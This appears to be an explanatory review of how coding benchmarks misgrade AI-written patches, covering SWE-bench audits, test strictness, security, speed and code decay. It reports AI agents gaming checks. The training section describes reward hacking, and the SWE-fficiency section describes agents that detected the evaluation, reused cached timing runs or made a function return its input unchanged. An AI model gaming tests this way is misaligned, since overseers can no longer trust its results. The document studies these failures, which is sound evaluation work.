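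The first batch of extra tests accounted for 10.3 of the 14.6 points. Tests based on adversarial patches added 3.3 points, and tests aimed at lines that hadn't run added only 1.0. That small gain fits the five-line example, in which the tests ran every line and still missed the bug.

Yu and colleagues found a similar drop, 16.5 points, on 150 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark, so harder tasks evidently don't guarantee stricter tests. The drop across the whole benchmark would be smaller, because they sampled only tasks that at least one agent had passed.

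PROBE and SWE-ABS retested patches from the same five leading agents, but their results differ widely. The table shows the percentage of tasks resolved.

| Agent | Original tests | With PROBE's tests | With SWE-ABS's tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRAE with Doubao-Seed-Code | 78.8 | 72.4 | 62.2 |
| live-SWE-agent with Gemini 3 Pro | 77.4 | 71.4 | 65.4 |
| Atlassian Rovo Dev | 76.8 | 68.8 | 61.2 |
| EPAM with Claude 4 Sonnet | 76.8 | 69.4 | 63.8 |
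| ACoder | 76.4 | 69.0 | 61.8 |

Either PROBE's tests miss many wrong patches or SWE-ABS's tests reject some good ones, and probably both. PROBE added tests to fewer than half of the tasks. Li and colleagues inspected 66 of the patches PROBE rejected and found at most one debatable case. SWE-ABS at first produced over-specific tests for 53 tasks, which Yu and colleagues found by hand and corrected. Without those tasks, the average drop is 11.2 points instead of 14.6.

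One of their examples is also debatable. It involves a request to change how Django, a web framework, passes a database password to another program. SWE-ABS's test rejects 25 patches because they fail when the password is a number instead of text. The reference patch handles that case, but Yu and colleagues' summary of the request doesn't mention it.

The scores also give a rough estimate of how often a wrong patch passes. If SWE-ABS's scores are exactly right, the leading agent failed to solve 37.8 per cent of the tasks, and the original tests accepted its patches for 44 per cent of those failures (16.6 of the 37.8 percentage points). With PROBE's scores the figure is 23 per cent. Both are well above the 10 per cent assumed earlier.

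### Systems optimised to pass tests

Developers often train models by rewarding programs that pass tests. If a wrong program passes, training makes the model more likely to write similar ones. Models trained this way sometimes pass the tests without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. Ma and colleagues cite this as a reason weak tests do more damage in training than in evaluation alone, since they distort what the model learns as well as its score.

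The error rates above don't measure how often this happens, because they count every wrong program that passes, and most of those could be ordinary mistakes. Yu and colleagues sorted 100 of the patches that SWE-ABS rejected and found that 47 had faulty logic and 35 were incomplete fixes, which handled the main case but missed others. They suspect that training on test results encourages such patches, and they may be right, but programmers in a hurry also write incomplete fixes.

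### Tests written by language models

PROBE and SWE-ABS start from a reference patch, which lets them discard any new test that a correct program fails. New software has no reference patch, so an agent has to write the tests from a description of what the program should do.

Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *TestSuiteBench*, measured how well agents write tests for 165 open-source applications. Each agent received a detailed specification, typically more than 5,000 words long, and wrote a full test suite. The researchers ran the suite on the real application and on an average of 74 mutants, each designed to violate one requirement. The best agent used Claude Opus 5. Nearly all its tests were valid, with the real application passing 96 per cent of them, but they detected only 55.5 per cent of the mutants. GPT-6 Astra's tests detected 50.1 per cent.

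The agents seem to have understood the specifications, because programs that Claude Opus 5 wrote from them passed 92 per cent of the reference tests. Letting the agents run the real application while they wrote their tests didn't raise the mutation scores. Many suites were too small or left out combinations of inputs. For example, one specification required a command to accept several file paths, and a mutant ignored every path after the first. GPT-5.6 Sol's test used a single path, so the mutant passed. Egashira and colleagues made the benchmark deliberately demanding. Most mutants fail exactly one test in a reference suite that typically has hundreds, so the benchmark measures how well agents find isolated faults.

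Shi and colleagues examined 14,320 tests that four models wrote for 895 complex Java functions, to see which inputs the tests left out. Where a missing value was a relevant input, the tests that ran successfully included one only 35 per cent of the time. The figure was 24 per cent for negative numbers and 39 per cent for empty inputs, but more than 93 per cent for true-or-false values. The tests also rarely checked the code that handles errors. Shi and colleagues note that tests written by people have the same bias towards normal inputs. Tests of the median function with this bias would include many short lists of positive numbers but no empty list.

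A model can also miss the same cases when it writes a program and when it writes the tests. If it doesn't account for empty lists, its function may crash on one, and its tests won't reveal the crash. Ma and colleagues found that model-written solutions easily passed tests from the same model but did much worse on official contest tests.

Common bugs are easy to catch, which can make generated tests look better than they are. Yang, Kuang and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Generate High-Quality Test Cases for Algorithm Problems?*, found that 20 test inputs from the best of 19 models, Qwen3-32B, caught 96 per cent of wrong contest submissions, about as many as two human experts' inputs. But when the model was shown a specific wrong program, it found an input that exposed the bug only 44 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent for the experts, who tried a sample of 20 problems. Similarly,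 Luo and colleagues found that one method of generating tests caught nearly all of an unfiltered collection of wrong programs, but only a little over half of a selection chosen to have different bugs. These experiments used models from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may do better.

Stricter generated tests can also reject correct code. *SWEPatchTest* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) had agents write tests for 619 real issues and ran the tests on 82,579 patches. GPT-5.6 Sol's tests rejected the most wrong patches, 89 per cent, but accepted only 50 per cent of the correct ones. If half the patches were correct, up to 19 per cent of those that passed its tests would still be wrong, because the tests reject so many correct ones. Its tests accepted the reference patch and judged every other patch correctly for only 9 per cent of the issues.

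A patch counts as "correct" here if it passed the official tests, so some of the disagreements may be due to flaws in those tests. Lu and colleagues describe an issue in Caddy, a web server, that asked for a setting to accept several network addresses. The official tests check the order of the addresses, but the agent's test didn't, so it accepted a patch that failed the official tests. The agent's test also required an error when the setting was empty, which led it to reject a patch that passed the official tests. The issue didn't mention either requirement.

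## How do unit tests reject correct programs?

The median task doesn't specify what should happen with an empty list. The reference raises an IndexError (Python's error for reading an item that isn't there), and the library version raises a StatisticsError. If someone writes a test by running the reference and recording the result, the test will require an IndexError and reject the library version.

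The person who wrote this test wouldn't notice the problem, because the reference solution passes. It appears only when somebody else solves the task differently. Benchmarks built from real software projects are especially prone to this problem because of where their tests come from.

### How SWE-bench turns an issue into a task

When someone reports a bug in an open-source project, a developer may respond with a pull request, a proposed change to the code. The project's maintainers discuss it and merge it if they approve. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 Python projects. It kept the merged ones that resolved a reported issue and also changed the project's test files, then separated each into a reference patch and its tests. It kept a task only if at least one test failed on the old code and passed once the patch was applied, which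 left 2,294 tasks.

An agent receives the issue and the old code, but not the tests. Its patch must pass all the fail-to-pass tests, which failed before the original fix and passed after it. It must also pass the regression tests, which passed both before and after that fix. These check that the patch hasn't broken anything else. Most tasks have only one fail-to-pass test, while the median number of regression tests is 51.

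This procedure requires little human work, but it checks the tests only against the old code with and without the reference patch, so it doesn't show whether a different correct patch would pass.

### Tests written for one particular change

A developer who writes tests for a pull request already has the finished code. The tests have to confirm that this code works and catch later edits that break it, so they can reasonably check the exact wording of an error message that is now in the project.

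OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes an issue in the machine learning library scikit-learn, where a user reported that a function ignored its "copy" setting. The developers decided to phase out the setting and worked out the wording of a warning while discussing the pull request. The test requires that warning word for word, including two version numbers. An agent would fail if it made the setting work or if it added a warning in its own words.

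To remove flawed tasks from SWE-bench, OpenAI had 93 software developers screen 1,699 of them, with three reviewing each one. They flagged 61.1 per cent for tests that might reject valid solutions and 38.3 per cent for vague issue descriptions. OpenAI removed 68.3 per cent in total. These figures probably overstate the problem, because one reviewer's serious objection was enough to remove a task. If each reviewer wrongly objected to 10 per cent of sound tasks, independently of the others, this rule would remove 27 per cent of them.

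OpenAI selected 500 of the remaining tasks for SWE-bench Verified. GPT-4o's best score rose from 16 per cent on the original benchmark to 33.2 per cent on the new one. The new benchmark had a larger share of easy tasks, but scores also rose among tasks of similar estimated difficulty, as would be expected if the screening removed unfair tasks.

### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI audited SWE-bench Verified again in February 2026, after the best score had risen only from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent in six months. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) covers 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model didn't consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked any flaw they reported.

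Reviewers found material flaws in 59.4 per cent of the 138 problems. In 35.5 per cent of all 138, the tests enforced details of one particular implementation. In 18.8 per cent, they checked for functionality that the problem description didn't mention. Another 5.1 per cent had miscellaneous flaws.

These percentages don't apply to the whole benchmark. OpenAI chose problems that o3 often failed, and unfair tests are one reason models fail, so the sample should contain an unusually large share of them. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) also warns that such a sample can't show how common the flaws are overall. The audit found about 82 flawed problems, or 16 per cent of all 500. The true share could be higher, because the audit didn't cover the other 362. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, a guide by a research organisation that runs the benchmark, gives an earlier estimate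 of 5 to 10 per cent.

One of the flawed tasks comes from Pylint, a tool for checking Python code. Pylint includes pyreverse, a program that draws diagrams of the classes in a piece of software. The issue asks pyreverse to use type hints, notes in the code such as `a: str`, which indicates that `a` is a piece of text. The reference patch does this with the help of a new function called `get_annotation`. The issue doesn't mention this name, but one of the test files contains this line:

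```python
from pylint.pyreverse.utils import get_annotation, get_visibility, infer_node
```

Python has to load these three functions before it can run any test in the file. If an agent gives its new function another name, or adds the same logic to an existing function, Python stops with an import error. The agent then fails even if its version of pyreverse draws every diagram correctly.

A task from SymPy, the mathematics library, has tests for functionality that the description leaves out. The original pull request fixed three issues with one function, but the task description includes only one of them. Agents often fix that issue correctly and then fail the tests for the other two. *PAIChecker* (2026) found 68 tasks in SWE-bench Verified in which the pull request and the issue didn't match in some way, including 12 with this kind of mismatch.

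### When a model remembers the original fix

A model can meet an unstated requirement if it saw the original fix during training. The tests for one task from the web framework Django require a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue doesn't explicitly request. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django had perhaps added such a parameter around version 4.1. The task was one of 31 that GPT-5.2 solved even though OpenAI had judged them almost impossible.

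OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question three models about every task, for up to 15 turns each, to test what they had memorized. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash each reproduced details of some original fixes. Gemini reproduced one task's description and fix when given only the task's ID. GPT-5's instructions included the reference patches, so a model judge checked that its questions hadn't revealed too much. The models had memorized some fixes, but the test didn't measure how much this raises their scores in ordinary use.

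Contamination can inflate scores on any benchmark, but when tests are too strict, it can favour a model that remembers hidden requirements over one that is better at fixing the reported problems. Suppose 20 of 100 tasks have tests with a hidden requirement. Model A can fix the reported problem in 80 per cent of tasks and remembers nothing, so it scores 64. Model B can fix only 75 per cent, but it remembers the hidden requirement for half of the 20 tasks and scores about 68. With fair tests, A would have led by 80 to 75.

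OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended that other developers do the same and switch to SWE-bench Pro.

### SWE-bench Pro

In *SWE-Bench Pro*, Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) tried to prevent both problems. They work at Scale AI, which supplies data for training and testing models. Their benchmark has 1,865 tasks, 731 of them public. To reduce contamination, they used private code from startups and open-source code whose licences they expected to discourage developers from training on it.

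To make the tests fairer, Deng and colleagues added a list of requirements to each task and, where necessary, the names of functions that the tests use. For example, if a test checks the exact wording of an error message, the requirements give that wording. Without these additions, GPT-5's score fell from 25.9 to 8.4 per cent and Claude Opus 4.1's from 22.7 to 8.2 per cent. Deng and colleagues attribute the drop to tests that reject valid solutions, but the requirements also help an agent work out what to build, so their removal could explain some of it. They acknowledge that correct solutions may still fail the tests even with the additions.

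In July 2026, OpenAI published *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an audit of the public tasks. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 tasks as suspicious. AI agents then investigated these by running tests and reading the code, and a researcher made the final decision on each, classing 200 as broken (27.4 per cent of the 731). Separately, five engineers reviewed each of the 286 and classed 249 as broken (34.1 per cent of the 731). OpenAI summarised the results as about 30 per cent and withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark.

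Some of the broken tasks reject correct programs because their tests enforce unstated details, or because their descriptions omit or contradict what the tests require. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* gives an example from Open Library, a project to catalogue every published book, in which the description asks for one space but the hidden test expects two. Other broken tasks have tests so weak that incomplete fixes pass, which the engineers named as the main problem in 9.4 per cent of all 731 tasks.

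The best score on the public tasks had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. If 30 per cent of the tasks are broken, the top model must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Weak tests, lucky guesses and memorised solutions could each explain some of these passes. The Decoder also reports that the analytics firm Artificial Analysis dropped the benchmark in mid-June because some models copied the fix from the project's record of past changes.

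### What outside audits found

The LessWrong post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, published the day after OpenAI first recommended SWE-bench Pro, reported an audit of 100 random tasks, done with help from Claude. The most common problem was weak tests, but one task required a wrong answer. The task came from a project called Flipt, whose "is not one of" operator had a bug when the developers wrote the tests. The operator should return true when asked whether 3 is not one of 5, 3.14159 and 4, but the test expects false. A commenter who had checked the whole benchmark estimated that 15 to 24 per cent of its tasks were unsolvable, and said they had reported the problem to the benchmark's makers but received no reply.

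Datacurve, which makes a rival benchmark called DeepSWE, measured how often SWE-bench Pro's tests misgrade patches. It had ten model configurations attempt 30 random SWE-bench Pro tasks three times each, then used a model judge to decide which patches were correct. SWE-bench Pro's tests rejected 24 per cent of the patches judged correct and accepted 8.5 per cent of those judged wrong, according to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*.

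Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, looked for over-strict tests in every task of SWE-bench Verified and every public task of SWE-bench Pro. They gave the task description and the tests to two model judges, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, and flagged a task only if both judged that some reasonable correct fix would fail. On tasks whose status was already known, this method flagged 89 per cent of the over-strict ones and 4 per cent of the sound ones. It flagged 23 per cent of the Verified tasks and 35 per cent of the Pro tasks. The error rates come from fairly clear cases, so the judges may do worse on borderline ones.

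The top 30 agents on SWE-bench Verified solved 31 per cent of the flagged tasks on average and 88 per cent of the others. This could be because the flagged tasks are harder, so Aggarwal and Hu had Claude Opus 5.5 loosen any requirement in those tasks' tests that the issue didn't specify. They kept a loosened version only if the old code still failed and the reference patch and other previously accepted patches still passed. They then retested 2,186 patches that had failed only the fail-to-pass tests, and 61 per cent passed.

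One of these tasks is to fix a Django date-selection tool that crashes when someone enters a huge year. The issue specifies only that the crash should stop, but the test requires the function to return the text "0-0-0". A patch that returns the submitted values, as the tool already does for other invalid dates, fixes the crash but fails the test.

### Why METR found so few

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found far fewer wrongly rejected patches in a small check within a larger study, *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026). Project maintainers reviewed 31 patches, covering 27 issues, that had failed SWE-bench Verified's tests. They found a valid patch for only one of the issues (3.7 per cent).

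The choice of projects doesn't seem to explain the low figure. The maintainers came from scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, and Aggarwal and Hu flagged 22 of the 95 tasks from these projects (23 per cent), the same share as in the whole benchmark.

More importantly, METR counted valid patches, while the audits counted tasks whose tests could reject a valid patch. If an agent's patch for the Pylint task lacks the function `get_annotation` and also draws the diagrams wrongly, the tests are too strict, but rejecting the patch is still correct. METR's maintainers also judged whether they would merge a patch, which is a stricter standard than whether it fixes the issue.

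The 31 patches came from a pilot and a later check, so they weren't a random sample. Even in a random sample, one case in 27 would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 18 per cent. The models in the study dated from mid-2024 to late 2025.

These differences may not account for the whole gap. If every patch that passed Aggarwal and Hu's loosened tests was correct, the original tests wrongly rejected about a third of the top 30 agents' failed attempts. A random sample of 27 failures would then almost never include just one wrongly rejected attempt. So some of the patches that passed the loosened tests are probably wrong.

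### Stricter tests or looser ones?

The empty list shows why loosening a test is risky. The table compares three ways a test suite for the median function can handle an empty list.

| What the function does with an empty list | Reasonable? | Test requires an IndexError | Test requires any error | No test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raises an IndexError (reference) | Yes | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |
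| Raises a StatisticsError (library version) | Yes | Rejects | Accepts | Accepts |
| Returns nothing | Yes | Rejects | Rejects | Accepts |
| Returns 0 | No | Rejects | Rejects | Accepts |

Each step to the right accepts another reasonable function, but the last step also accepts a function that returns a median of 0 for a list with no numbers. A test that allowed either an error or an empty result would judge all four functions correctly. But whoever writes that test has to think of every reasonable behaviour in advance, which is much harder in a large project.

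Aggarwal and Hu measured this risk by having the model loosen tests that neither judge had flagged. Of the patches that had failed the original tests, 29 per cent passed the loosened ones, and most of these were for five tasks. In four of those tasks, the patches they inspected fixed the reported case but missed a related one, so the original tests had correctly rejected them.

Loosened tests for flagged tasks can also be too permissive. Another Pylint issue asks the program to stop storing data in a certain folder and to follow a standard that specifies a different one. The original test requires a third folder, so patches that use the replacement folder named in the issue fail. The loosened test accepts that folder, but it would also accept an unsuitable one such as `/tmp/pylint`.

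Stricter tests can reject correct programs. As the previous section described, Yu and colleagues had to correct new tests for 53 of the 500 tasks because those tests depended on details of the reference patch. The table shows how the scores of the same five agents change with Yu and colleagues' stricter tests and with Aggarwal and Hu's looser ones. The last column combines both changes, which is possible because Yu and colleagues retested patches that had passed, while Aggarwal and Hu retested patches that had failed.

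| Agent | Stricter tests | Original tests | Looser tests | Both changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRAE with Doubao-Seed-Code | 62.2% | 78.8% | 87.8% | 71.2% |
| live-SWE-agent with Gemini 3 Pro | 65.4% | 77.4% | 86.0% | 74.0% |
| Atlassian Rovo Dev | 61.2% | 76.8% | 87.6% | 72.0% |
| EPAM with Claude 4 Sonnet | 63.8% | 76.8% | 84.4% | 71.4% |
| ACoder | 61.8% | 76.4% | 83.8% | 69.2% |

The combined scores aren't reliable estimates, because each change probably goes too far. But the choice of tests moves every agent's score by at least 20 points, while the original scores differ by less than 3 points. It also changes the ranking, with Rovo Dev last of the five under the stricter tests and second under the looser ones.

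Another solution is to keep the strict test and state its requirements in the task, as SWE-bench Pro does. This is fairer, but part of the task then becomes following someone else's design. The LessWrong audit also found that many of SWE-bench Pro's requirement lists include implementation details that no test checks.

Datacurve wrote each DeepSWE task from scratch, along with a program that checks the code's observable behaviour instead of a particular implementation, as Epoch AI explains. In Datacurve's comparison, these programs rejected only 1.1 per cent of correct patches and accepted 0.3 per cent of wrong ones. However, Datacurve was evaluating its own product, and the figures depend on its model judge's verdicts. DeepSWE also has only 113 tasks, compared with the 2,294 that SWE-bench's automated procedure produced.

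## What does a passing test suite leave unmeasured?

Even a test suite that never misjudged what a program does would leave out other things that matter about code. This median function returns the right answer for every list that has a median:

```python
def median(xs):
    xs = list(xs)
    while len(xs) > 2:
        xs.remove(min(xs))
        xs.remove(max(xs))
    return sum(xs) / len(xs)
```

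The function removes the smallest and largest numbers until only one or two remain, then averages what is left. A test with four numbers finishes instantly. But the function searches the list again for every number it removes, so doubling the list roughly quadruples the time. With a million numbers it would take hours, while the version that sorts the list takes about a second.

Speed is one of five qualities that tests of function usually leave out.

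| Quality | How a median function could pass its tests and still fall short |
|---|---|
| Readability | It takes 80 lines to do a six-line job |
| Scope | It arrives in a patch that also reformats 40 unrelated files |
| Fit with the codebase | It repeats code that the project already keeps in a shared module |
| Security | It accepts the list as text and runs whatever code the text contains |
| Speed | It searches the list again for every number it removes |

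Security and speed depend partly on how a program behaves, so a tester can attack the program or time it. Running the program doesn't reveal its readability, scope or fit, because these are properties of the code itself.

As test scores approach their maximum, these qualities matter more for comparing models. Kadam's *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) reports that the leading system on SWE-bench Verified had reached 97 per cent by September 2026.

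### Would maintainers merge the patch?

A maintainer deciding whether to merge a patch can consider all these qualities at once. In the study that included the small check on wrongly rejected patches, METR also compared such decisions with SWE-bench Verified's test results. Four active maintainers, two from scikit-learn and one each from Sphinx and pytest, reviewed 296 patches by five models for 95 issues. Of these patches, 265 had passed the tests, and the other 31 were the failed patches used in that check.

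The maintainers reviewed patches on GitHub, as they do for real pull requests, and METR didn't tell them whether a person or a model had written each one. They either accepted the patch or requested changes and gave the main reason. METR asked them to apply their normal standards, except that a patch didn't need to include its own tests, which favoured the models. In the main analysis, METR counted every patch that failed SWE-bench's tests as rejected.

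Maintainers can also reject good patches, so METR had them review 47 of the original human-written patches, all of which the projects had merged. They accepted only 68 per cent. Most of the rejections seem to have been over small matters, because the maintainers rated the average human patch as 90 per cent of the way to being mergeable. METR used the 68 per cent as a baseline:

$$\text{adjusted merge rate} = \frac{\text{raw merge rate}}{0.68}$$

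If the maintainers merged 34 per cent of a model's patches, its adjusted rate is therefore 50 per cent. The test scores are not adjusted, since the human patches pass all the tests.

The adjustment is exact only under certain assumptions. Let q be the share of a model's patches that deserve merging, a the probability that a maintainer accepts a deserving patch, and b the probability that they accept an undeserving one. The adjusted rate is then

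$$\frac{qa + (1-q)b}{a} = q + (1-q)\frac{b}{a}$$

The adjusted rate equals the share of patches that deserve merging only if maintainers never accept a bad patch. If they accept 10 per cent of bad patches, and 30 per cent of all patches deserve merging, the adjusted rate is about 40 per cent. The adjusted rates could also be too low, because the maintainers may have recognised some of the human patches and accepted them for that reason, which would make the baseline too high.

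Adjusted merge rates averaged 24.2 percentage points below the test scores (standard error 2.7), and unadjusted rates averaged 34.9 points below. METR summarises this as roughly half of the test-passing patches being unfit to merge. The share implied by its averages is a little over 40 per cent with the adjustment and about 60 per cent without it.

The standard error doesn't include the uncertainty in the baseline, which is based on only 47 patches. The true acceptance rate for human patches could plausibly be anywhere from 55 to 81 per cent. By a rough calculation from METR's averages, the gap would then be between about 16 and 30 points, so it is real but its size is uncertain.

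The maintainers sorted their reasons for rejection into three main categories. Some patches didn't fix the issue or had bugs, some broke other code, and some had poor code quality, such as being verbose or ignoring the project's conventions. Only code quality is clearly outside what functional tests measure. Patches in the first two categories passed because the tests didn't check enough, so the 24.2 points include both incomplete tests and qualities that functional tests don't measure.

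The reasons patches failed varied between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but more of its test-passing patches didn't do what the issue required. Claude 4 Opus had barely more patches merged than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but far more of its failures were only about code quality. Claude 4.5 Sonnet then improved mainly on code quality, where GPT-5 was substantially weaker than the Anthropic models.

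Maintainers' fussiness about details doesn't seem to explain the gap. METR repeated the analysis with a lower standard, counting a patch as a success if a maintainer rated it at least 80 per cent of the way to being mergeable. About 85 per cent of the human patches met that standard, but the models' scores were still only about half their test scores.

METR doesn't conclude that the models are incapable of writing mergeable code. Each model had one attempt and no feedback, while human developers normally revise a patch after a maintainer comments on it. Better prompts might also fix many of the quality problems. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and later models may do better.

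The study also provides little evidence about whether the gap is growing. Merge rates rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but the standard error was 5.5. When METR included only models that were the best available at release, the difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. The trend was reversed in scikit-learn.

An earlier METR comparison covered 18 tasks and one model, and METR's own staff were the reviewers. Human solutions to those tasks changed more than 500 lines on average, compared with about 17 in the later study. A 17-line fix leaves little room for bad design, so the later results may not apply to larger pieces of work.

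### Working code that an attacker can exploit

Maintainers can overlook security flaws, so researchers also test for them directly. In *BaxBench*, Vero, Mündler and colleagues (2025) had eleven models write backends, the parts of web applications that run on a server and respond to users' requests. The 392 tasks combine 28 scenarios with 14 programming frameworks. Each scenario has functional tests and exploits, which are attacks that security experts wrote for that kind of application.

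For example, a calculator on a server might receive an expression as text and return the result. In Python, the simplest solution is the built-in function `eval`, which runs any text as code. `eval("2 + 3")` returns 5, and a calculator built this way could pass every arithmetic test. But an attacker can send a command instead of a sum, and the server will run it.

The best model on the functional tests, OpenAI's o1, solved about 60 per cent of the tasks. For each model, exploits succeeded against about half of the programs that passed. The highest share of programs that were both correct and resistant to the exploits was 35 per cent, for o3-mini, and two other models also beat o1 on this measure. A developer who chose the model with the best functional score would therefore have chosen a less secure one.

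A successful exploit proves that a program is insecure, but a program that withstands one attack may still be vulnerable to others. The 35 per cent is therefore an upper limit on how often the code was both correct and secure.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, tested agents on existing projects. "Vibe coding" means describing a program to a model and using the result with little or no review. Their benchmark, SusVibes, has 186 feature requests covering 79 types of security weakness. To make each task, they choose a feature in which developers fixed a vulnerability, go back to the version before the fix, and delete the feature. The agent has to write it again from a description that doesn't mention security. The project's older tests check whether the feature works, and tests added with the fix check whether the vulnerability has returned.

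Tests written alongside a fix can require one particular implementation, as some tests in SWE-bench do. Zhao and colleagues therefore checked all the security tests by hand and revised those that depended on details of the original fix.

The table shows the results for four models in the same agent framework, SWE-agent.

| Model | Works | Works and is secure | Share of working solutions that are insecure |
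|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 57.0% | 11.8% | 79% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37.1% | 12.9% | 65% |
| Kimi K2 | 21.5% | 5.4% | 75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 18.3% | 6.5% | 65% |

Claude 4 Sonnet solved far more tasks than Gemini 3 Pro but produced slightly fewer solutions that were also secure.

One of its insecure solutions was a password check for Django. The function returned "no" immediately for an account without a usable password. Django deliberately does some slow extra work when a username doesn't exist, so that the response time doesn't reveal whether the account is real. An attacker could therefore time the responses and learn which usernames are real. An ordinary test would still pass, because "no" is the correct answer in both cases.

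Every SusVibes task involves a feature that human programmers once got wrong in the same way, so these percentages don't apply to code in general. They do show that the agents repeat these known mistakes on most of the tasks.

Warnings about security helped only a little. When Zhao and colleagues told Claude 4 Sonnet which type of weakness to avoid, the share of secure solutions rose from 11.8 to 15.1 per cent, while the share that worked fell from 57.0 to 55.4 per cent. When the model had to identify the likely weaknesses itself, 14.5 per cent of solutions were secure but only 50.0 per cent worked. Vero and colleagues saw a similar trade-off with detailed warnings, but a general reminder to follow good security practice improved the three reasoning models they tried, which work through a problem before answering.

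The problem persists in newer models. In Kadam's tests of thirteen current models, frontier agents wrote working but insecure code on about four in ten of all SusVibes tasks, compared with 45 per cent for Claude 4 Sonnet in the table. Kadam also found that security improves as models become more capable, so the gap may narrow, but a passing functional test is still weak evidence that code is safe.

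### Correct but slow

Unit tests have to run quickly, so they tend to use small inputs, on which slow code takes about as long as fast code. To measure speed separately, *SWE-fficiency* (Ma, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025) uses 498 changes that experts made to speed up nine Python libraries, including numpy and pandas. For each change, an agent receives the original code and a slow example program that uses it, and must make the program run faster without failing the library's existing tests.

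The score for one task, the speedup ratio, compares the agent's improvement with the expert's:

$$SR = \frac{\text{agent's speedup}}{\text{expert's speedup}}$$

If the expert made the program 5 times faster and the agent made it 1.2 times faster, the ratio is 1.2/5, or 0.24. A patch that fails the tests counts as leaving the speed unchanged. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the ratios, which is the number of tasks divided by the sum of their reciprocals.

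| Model | Overall score | Fails tests | Slower than before | Faster, but not than the expert's | Faster than the expert's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 0.225 | 9% | 1% | 47% | 43% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.148 | 11% | 3% | 34% | 52% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.102 | 14% | 3% | 36% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.024 | 35% | 11% | 33% | 21% |

Claude 4.5 Opus had the best score, at less than a quarter of the experts' level, yet it beat the expert on 43 per cent of tasks. The score is a harmonic mean, which gives great weight to the worst results. With ratios of 1.5 on one task and 0.05 on another, the ordinary average is about 0.78, but the harmonic mean is about 0.10. Agents often matched the experts on easy tasks and missed most of the possible gain on hard ones. The choice of average also affects the ranking, since GPT-5.2 beat the experts more often than Claude 4.5 Opus did.

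On one pandas task, the expert restructured the code to avoid a slow data format and made the program 20.5 times faster. Claude 3.7 Sonnet added a shortcut for data with no missing values and made it 2.3 times faster. Ma and colleagues found that agents tended to take shortcuts like this throughout the study. Some agents relied on properties of the example program, such as the exact shape of its data, so the gain would disappear with slightly different input. One agent made a pandas function return its input unchanged, which was fast and worked for the example but would break other programs.

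A few agents tried to detect whether the evaluation was running, or saved a result from one timed run to reuse in the next. The team added checks that reject both tricks. A timing test can therefore be as easy to exploit as a functional one, and it also covers only the inputs someone chose.

More capable models don't necessarily write faster code. Across Kadam's thirteen models, maintainability and security rose with capability, but efficiency didn't.

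### Code that gets worse as agents extend it

Poor design often does no harm until somebody has to change the program, and most benchmarks stop before then. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy et al., 2026) gives agents 36 problems divided into 196 checkpoints. At each checkpoint, the agent has to add features to the code it wrote at earlier ones. One problem starts with a tool that searches Python files, then adds support for two more programming languages, new kinds of search and automatic corrections, and finally three further languages. An agent that builds Python's rules into every part of the first version will have to rewrite much of it later.

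The researchers measured two kinds of decay. Verbosity is the share of lines that are duplicates of other code or match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code. Structural erosion is the share of a program's complexity that sits in its most complicated functions. It relies on cyclomatic complexity (CC), which is roughly one plus the number of points where a function can take different paths. The reference median function has one "if" and therefore a CC of 2. Each function f gets a "mass", and erosion is the share of the total mass in functions with a CC above 10:

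$$\text{mass}(f) = CC(f) \times \sqrt{\text{lines}(f)} \qquad \text{Erosion} = \frac{\sum_{CC(f) > 10} \text{mass}(f)}{\sum_{f} \text{mass}(f)}$$

Suppose a program has one function with a CC of 25 and 100 lines, and ten functions with a CC of 5 and 25 lines each. The large function has a mass of 250 and the small ones have 25 each, so erosion is 250/500, or 0.5.

Erosion rose in 77 per cent of the agents' runs and verbosity in 75.5 per cent. In one problem, the main function written by Claude Opus 4.7 grew from 38 to 240 lines over eight checkpoints. It handled seven command-line options with seven near-identical pairs of branches, which a short helper function could have replaced.

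Orlanski and colleagues applied the same measures to 473 open-source Python projects. Erosion averaged 0.68 in the agents' code and 0.34 in the projects, while verbosity averaged 0.44 and 0.19. Erosion also rose over time in 53 per cent of the projects, so decay isn't unique to agents. The agents' code decayed several times faster per step, but this comparison is less reliable than the comparison of averages because the steps differed. An agent's step was a whole new set of features, while a project's was the interval between two sampled changes.

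No agent solved any problem from start to finish. The best, GPT-5.5, passed all the tests at 14.8 per cent of checkpoints. This measure is harsh because tests carry over from earlier checkpoints, so one early mistake can make every later checkpoint fail. GPT-5.5 passed the new tests at 28.1 per cent of checkpoints and the core feature tests at 66.8 per cent.

Across all agents, the pass rate for core features fell from 64.6 per cent at the start of a problem to 35.5 per cent at the end. Decay may have contributed, but later features may just be harder to write. The study doesn't separate the two, so it remains uncertain how much harm the extra erosion does in practice.

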